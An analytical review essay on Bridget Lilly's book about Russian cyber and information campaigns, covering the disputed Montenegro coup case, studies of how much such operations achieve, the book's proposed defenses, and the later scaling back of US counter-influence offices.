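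Montenegrins still argue about whether politics decided the case. Mandić was speaker of parliament when both courts ruled in his favor. Djukanović's old party accused the courts of helping to rewrite the truth, according to MINA's *Acquittal in "Coup d'etat" case serious blow to integrity of Montenegrin judiciary*. Portal Analitika mocked the outcome in the headline of *ZVANIČNO* (2026), asking whether the two Russians were now officially journalists and Dikić a tourist. But the convictions raise the same suspicion, because they came while Djukanović was president and his party ran the government.

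The acquittal leaves open the possibility that there was a plot. Reuters' *Montenegro court acquits 13 in retrial over alleged election day plot* still described Shishmakov and Popov as Russian intelligence officers when it reported the 2024 verdict, and their presence in a Serbian plot would need explaining. But prosecutors had two trials and nearly a decade to prove a coup attempt and failed, so writers should now call it an alleged plot.

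### What remains of the Montenegro chapter

In the ebook, Lilly's chapter title refers to Montenegro withstanding a "Russian-Sponsored Coup". A library catalog lists a milder version, in which the country "withstood a great power onslaught". The milder title has proved easier to defend, because the Court of Appeal had already annulled all the convictions in the coup case 19 months before the book came out in September 2022. The Journal of Cyber Policy praised Lilly for not wavering in her attributions, but she should have been less certain about this one.

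Several of Lilly's claims depend on the plot being real, including that Russia sponsored an attempt to overthrow the government of a future NATO member and that Moscow was prepared to combine hacking with political violence in this campaign. That combination makes Montenegro look like the most extreme of the seven cases. Any reading of the election-day DDoS attacks as cover for the coup also depends on the plot being real, as does any pattern in her case comparison that counts the plot as one of Russia's accompanying actions.

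The rest of the chapter does not depend on the plot. FireEye's evidence on the phishing does not come from the defendants, and Sputnik's articles are public. Russia openly opposed Montenegro's NATO membership and punished the country economically, but Montenegro joined anyway. So Lilly can still count the campaign as a failure without the plot, though a less dramatic one.

### Measuring success

In chapter 10, Lilly compares how far Russia achieved its aims in each of the seven campaigns. She finds mixed results, with Norway and Montenegro among Russia's failures. The approach is sensible, but Russia rarely announces its aims, so she has to infer most of them from its actions. The same result can count as a success or a failure depending on how ambitious she assumes the aim was.

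Russia mostly failed when it had a concrete aim. Estonia did not move the statue back, Norway hosted the Marines, Montenegro entered NATO and Macron beat Le Pen. The main exception is the 2016 U.S. election, which Russia's preferred candidate won, although that does not show that Russia's campaign changed the result.

The campaigns' success seems to depend more on the audience than on the hacking. Russian messages appealed to some of Estonia's Russian speakers, Russian-speaking Germans and Montenegrins who identify as Serbs. Norway had no comparable group, and Sputnik gave up there. Giles (2023), a British specialist on the Russian military, similarly holds that Russian cyber and information warfare depends on the physical environment and human factors. A speaker in New Lines Institute's *Putin's Long Shadow in the Balkans* says Russia also works in the region through athletes, social media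 influencers and the Serbian Orthodox Church.

### What outside studies found

In the best-known direct test, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 US election campaign. They matched the users' answers to the posts in their feeds to compare how attitudes changed among people with more and less exposure to accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency.

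One percent of the users, about 15 people in this sample, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Exposure was also concentrated among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. Ordinary news media and American politicians supplied far more of what people saw. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

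The result is good evidence against large effects from Russian tweets, but weaker evidence against small ones. A simple survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. Following the same people over time is more precise, but would still miss a shift of a few tenths of a point. The study also did not test the effect of the hacked Democratic emails, which reached voters through newspapers and television.

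Other researchers have studied whether such operations achieve anything of strategic value. *Modern Hybrid Warfare* (2025), by Ryan Maness and Brandon Valeriano, examines Russia's cyberattacks, propaganda and energy pressure against Ukraine and the West, and concludes that these methods are a permanent part of conflict but have not been decisive. Cyber operations became less severe after the invasion of February 2022, and Russia used missiles and drones to destroy Ukrainian infrastructure. By trying to use gas supplies against Europe, Russia lost most of its pipeline exports there. Wilde compares Russia's cyber campaign against Ukraine to strategic bombing, which rarely breaks a population's will but keeps attracting leaders who want a cheap solution.

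One explanation, from Maschmeyer (2021), is that hackers can usually improve the speed, intensity or control of an attack only by sacrificing some of the other two. They have to work secretly inside systems that somebody else controls. If they hurry, they have less time to find a way to do serious damage and are more likely to make mistakes. If they aim for greater damage, they run a higher risk of being discovered or causing effects they did not intend. DDoS attacks are fast and easy to control, but they tend to do little lasting damage, as the Estonian and Bulgarian cases show.

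However, "decisive" is a demanding standard, and most of this evidence comes from a war. An operation that fails to win a war can still embarrass a party or occupy a government for months, and most of Lilly's cases are of this smaller kind.

### The long-term reply

Defenders of Lilly's view can answer that all these tests measure the wrong effect. According to her book, Russia keeps trying to sow distrust after elections, using whatever themes divide a society. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), introducing an event on the book, described Moscow's goal as conflict and chaos short of war. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* goes further and argues that Russia's main effort is to shape its opponents' decisions. An expert interviewed by EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project against Russian disinformation, gives nuclear intimidation as an example. In this account,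 years of groundwork had made Western leaders afraid to confront Russia before it openly threatened them in 2022.

This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute. A campaign counts as a success if Russia's candidate wins, and also if he loses, because its aim can then be described as spreading distrust. Montenegro could count as a success on these terms, because half the country now distrusts its courts over the coup case. Yet much of that distrust comes from Montenegrin politicians and prosecutors. According to Small Wars Journal's *Disinformation as a Strategic Weapon* (2025), Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, warns that overstating such operations helps the people who run them. Rid describes the operations as often clumsy and sometimes counterproductive.

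To test the theory, researchers could measure trust in elections and courts before and after a campaign, both in the target country and in similar countries that Russia did not target. If trust fell no more in the target country than in the others, that would count against the theory. Even a larger fall could have domestic causes, so researchers could also compare people within one country whose exposure to the campaign differed for reasons unrelated to their politics.

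Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas (2018) measured the effect of Russian television in Ukraine, where accidents of geography determined which places near the border could receive it. Reception raised the vote for pro-Russian parties in 2014, mostly among people who already leaned toward Russia. Among firmly pro-Western Ukrainians, it had little effect or even backfired. The study did not cover hacking or trust in elections, but researchers could use the same design to test whether years of Russian messaging reduce that trust.

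## The defenses the book recommends and how reviewers judged it

In chapter 11, Lilly makes four groups of recommendations for the United States and its allies: collect better data on Russian activities, protect against the cyber operations Russia is most likely to use, make the public more resilient to disinformation, and defend against associated operations, which fill the political, economic, social and military rows of the CHAOS chart. She argues that the defenses have to be permanent because Russia's information warfare is "sustained and unceasing".

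### Publishing more about attacks

Lilly wants governments to publish more of what they know about cyber operations against them and the people responsible. This makes it harder for Moscow to deny its part in a campaign. Estonia never had the proof to hold Moscow accountable for the 2007 attacks, whereas the EU could impose sanctions after German investigators named one of the Bundestag hackers. More published data would also give researchers more cases to compare.

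Timing matters a good deal. Germany took five years to name its suspect, and France took eight to publicly blame the GRU for hacking Macron's campaign. Both came long after people had voted. US officials acted faster in early February 2022, just after Lilly finished the book, when they announced that Russia was planning to fake a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. Will Byrnes, who reviewed the book for his blog Coot's Reviews, cites this disclosure in support of her proposal. It probably made the pretext less believable, but Russia still invaded three weeks later.

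American agencies were fast again in October 2024, when a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up mail ballots marked for Trump. County officials called it a fake the same day. The next day, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly announced that Russian actors had made it. But each of these quick announcements gives the other side a hint about how it was caught.

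### Making break-ins harder

Lilly also recommends that the federal government pay for cyber-awareness training for state and local campaigns. The training would interrupt a Russian operation at its first step, when someone opens a spear-phishing message, as happened at the Bundestag. Political campaigns are easy targets because they hire in a hurry, depend on volunteers and would rather spend their money on advertising. American campaign finance law makes this worse, because free help from a security company can count as an illegal corporate donation. In 2019, the Federal Election Commission allowed one nonprofit, Defending Digital Campaigns, to give federal candidates and parties free or cheap protection. Lilly's proposal would reach smaller campaigns at the state and local level.

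Training alone is a weak defense against phishing. In *Digital Mindhunters*, a 2024 CyberWire podcast interview about her spy novel of the same name, Lilly says that friends of hers still fall for the practice phishing messages used in training. She thinks intelligence offers little protection if the right message arrives at the right moment. In a 2025 experiment by Grant Ho and colleagues with about 19,500 employees of a California hospital system, training lowered the failure rate by an average of only 1.7 percent.

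Security keys work better than courses. A user has to plug in or tap one of these small devices to log in, so a stolen password is useless without it. Google reported in 2018 that no employee had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. A local campaign with a small federal grant should probably buy keys before courses.

Neither would have stopped the DDoS attacks on Estonia and Bulgaria. Election offices need a service that filters out attack traffic, and they need to keep vote counting off systems the public can reach online, as Bulgaria did with its paper ballots.

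Lilly's cases mostly concern parties, parliaments and campaigns, so they offer little guidance on protecting voter rolls or counting machines. *Securing U.S. Elections*, a 2022 RAND report by Lilly and six co-authors, gives officials a method for ranking cybersecurity risks in election infrastructure.

### Leaks, false stories and the press

A hack-and-leak operation needs someone to publicize what the hackers stole. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy, Lilly wants media outlets to agree on standards for reporting stories that they suspect come from foreign propagandists. French newspapers showed restraint in covering a leak in 2017, but it came so late in the election campaign that the example only weakly supports the idea.

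The 2024 election was a better test. Iranian hackers stole documents from Trump's campaign and offered them to Politico, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, all of which declined to publish them. Lilly told CyberWire that journalists had become more discerning and that the country had been "a lot smarter" than in 2016. Nine days after the interview came out, the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published one of the documents, the campaign's research file on JD Vance. The file made little difference to the race, partly because much of it was already public. Large outlets can evidently limit a leak's reach by agreeing not to publish it, but independent writers can still do so.

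The Democratic emails stolen in 2016 pose a harder problem, because they were genuine and newsworthy. They showed officials of a supposedly neutral party organization favoring Clinton over Bernie Sanders. If editors had agreed to ignore all stolen material, they would have kept this from voters. Under a more sensible standard, editors would check the documents, report only what matters, and tell readers in the same story who stole the material and why. American outlets would have to adopt this standard voluntarily, since the First Amendment keeps the government from imposing it.

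In the same interview, Lilly called for a central fact-checking organization that people could consult when they see a shocking story, such as the false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. Perry Carpenter, the host, objected that people who dislike a verdict decide the fact-checker is biased. Lilly conceded that making the body bipartisan might not be enough, but could not think of a better solution.

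Carpenter has the stronger case. In April 2022, the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board with a more modest role, and critics immediately compared it to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. The department suspended the board within three weeks and abolished it that August. The false Pentagon story was debunked without any central body, when the local fire department said there had been no explosion. In Germany's Lisa case, the protesters did not believe the police and probably would not have believed a fact-checker. Joshua Huminski, a national security analyst, makes a similar point about media education in the foreign affairs magazine Diplomatic Courier. He thinks it would help the general population but do little for people already drawn to extremist stories, who are the most likely to act on them.

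Lilly now also worries about deepfakes, realistic fake audio or video made with AI. In a 2024 talk that ExtraHop summarized, she called them extremely cost-effective and mentioned a robocall that imitated Joe Biden before that year's New Hampshire primary and reportedly cost $500. Steve Kramer, an American political consultant who had worked for Biden's Democratic rival Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning the call and said he wanted to warn people about AI. Phillips's campaign denied any knowledge of it. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The example supports Lilly's point about cost, but it isn't evidence of what Russia does, because the call wasn't Russian. The Russians behind the Bucks County video apparently used a camera and props rather than a deepfake. Lilly later said the robocall seemed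 to have had little effect because turnout was still high, but this is weak evidence because nobody knows what turnout would have been without the call.

### Money and other associated operations

To counter associated operations, Lilly recommends that political parties disclose their sources of funding, which could expose Russian influence long before any hacking begins. The clearest case is France, where Marine Le Pen's party borrowed about €9 million from a Russian bank in 2014, saying that French banks had refused to lend to it. Journalists uncovered the loan that year, but more than 10 million people still voted for Le Pen in the 2017 runoff. Disclosure lets voters take such a loan into account, but many may not mind it.

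Russian money also reaches politicians and commentators in ways that party disclosure would miss. In a second CyberWire interview, in December 2024, Lilly described Voice of Europe, a Prague-based website that she said had channeled Russian money to far-right European politicians. She also pointed to recent US indictments over payments to influencers. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with secretly putting nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that paid popular right-wing commentators for videos. The commentators said they had not known the source of the money. Because none of the commentators was a party or a candidate, prosecutors relied on the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests in the United States to register with the government.

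Disclosure cannot counter open pressure, such as the ban on Montenegrin wine or the threat to aim missiles at Norway. NATO's backing probably matters more in such cases.

Byrnes liked the funding proposal but called it a "non-starter" in Washington because many of the legislators who would have to pass it benefit from the secrecy. He expected some of them to resist the training program too but thought individual states might adopt it.

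### What became of the American defenses

When Lilly wrote the book, the United States had several federal offices doing roughly what she recommends. Most of them have since closed or shrunk.

The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked and exposed foreign propaganda, shut down in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew its authority. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the small office that had replaced it. In a memo dated February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which was set up in 2017 after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. She also limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which makes another case like the Tennessee one less likely.

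CISA, which helps states and counties protect their election systems, put 17 employees who had worked on election security on leave that month, according to the Associated Press. It also stopped funding a center that election offices used to share warnings about attacks. In August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign meddling. All three agencies that traced the Bucks County video to Russia had cut back this kind of work within a year of tracing the video.

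Rubio and Bondi defended the closures as protection for free speech. Rubio accused the State Department's office of helping to silence Americans, and Bondi wrote of ending the risk of "weaponization". Officials in earlier administrations had pressed social media companies about posts by Americans. The Supreme Court threw out the main lawsuit over this in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never ruled on whether the officials had broken the law. But because the complaint is about pressure on platforms, it is a poor reason to stop warning county clerks that someone is probing their voter rolls. Those warnings are closer to what Lilly wants than anything to do with moderating posts.

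The Atlantic Council's *In the fight against foreign information manipulation, the US can't afford to disarm* proposes that units within the states take on part of the work. When these units suspected a foreign campaign, they would give accurate information to local media, civil society groups and trusted community leaders, without suppressing anyone's speech. The article cites the Ohio National Guard's 179th Cyberspace Wing as a model for a larger military role. State units might well earn more trust than a federal office, but they would struggle to identify who was behind a campaign. Bucks County could say within hours that the ballots in the video were fake, but only federal agencies with intelligence on Russia could say who had made them.

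The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first national vote since these closures. Researchers will have to compare them with earlier elections carefully, because a shorter public list of Russian operations could mean that fewer officials were looking for them. Lilly's method would be especially vulnerable to this problem because it depends on public attribution.

### Endorsements and reviews

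The publisher's page for Lilly's book carries three endorsements, at least two of them from people with ties to the work. Michael Rich, who praises its "extraordinary breadth", was president of RAND, Lilly's employer. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, was the external reader of the dissertation behind the book. He was also the White House's cybersecurity coordinator during the 2016 election, so he knew the American case firsthand. The third endorser, Martin Libicki, is a leading writer on cyberwar who had worked at RAND for many years. He credits Lilly with showing how closely Russia combines cyber operations with propaganda. These opinions are informed, but they are not independent reviews.

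The same page quotes four reviews, none from a scholarly journal. One is from the Journal of Cyber Policy, a website that shares its name with an academic journal. Its reviewer calls the book "the most compelling proof of attacks I've ever seen", welcomes its firm attributions and miscounts its seven case studies as eight. The reviewer is most persuasive in predicting that American politics would obstruct the book's recommendations, asking how a country can fight an information war "it won't admit it's in". The reviewer's explanation, that Republicans had a strong interest in denying the problem because Russia had helped their candidate, is partisan, but the prediction has held up well.

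Byrnes wrote the fullest of these reviews, in April 2022, from an advance copy. He found the book's first chapter, on how Russia's leaders see the world, fascinating, and thought the seven cases were its main strength. He called the account of Lilly's charting tool "skippable" for general readers and complained that in every chapter she announces her points, makes them and then repeats them. He also wanted her to include operations that are plainly Russian but lack public proof.

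His own review is a good argument against that last request. He bets in it that "Q", the anonymous author behind the QAnon conspiracy theory, was Russian or had Russian pay, training or advice. Two months earlier, two teams of language analysts had concluded that the likely authors were a South African software developer and an American who ran the message board where Q posted. Lilly's rule about public attribution excludes such guesses, and the Montenegro case makes the rule look too loose, if anything.

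The publisher quotes Diplomatic Courier's review, which calls the book "complex and multilayered" and its case studies "brimming with detail and nuance". In the magazine's December 2022 review of *Putin's Trolls*, by the Finnish journalist Jessikka Aro, Huminski treats Lilly's book as the cyber part of a larger picture, alongside Thomas Rid's history of Soviet and Russian disinformation and Mark Galeotti's study of the Russian bureaucracy. He thinks nobody has yet combined these parts into one theory.

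The fourth review, from the blog Arcadia Pod, also appears on Goodreads, where 30 readers have given the book an average of 4.4 out of 5. Several found the opening chapters on method difficult. One reader, in July 2024, wanted more specific countermeasures and more examples of countries that had resisted successfully, but wrongly listed the annexation of Crimea among the case studies. The US Army War College library includes the book in its reading guide on Russian disinformation.
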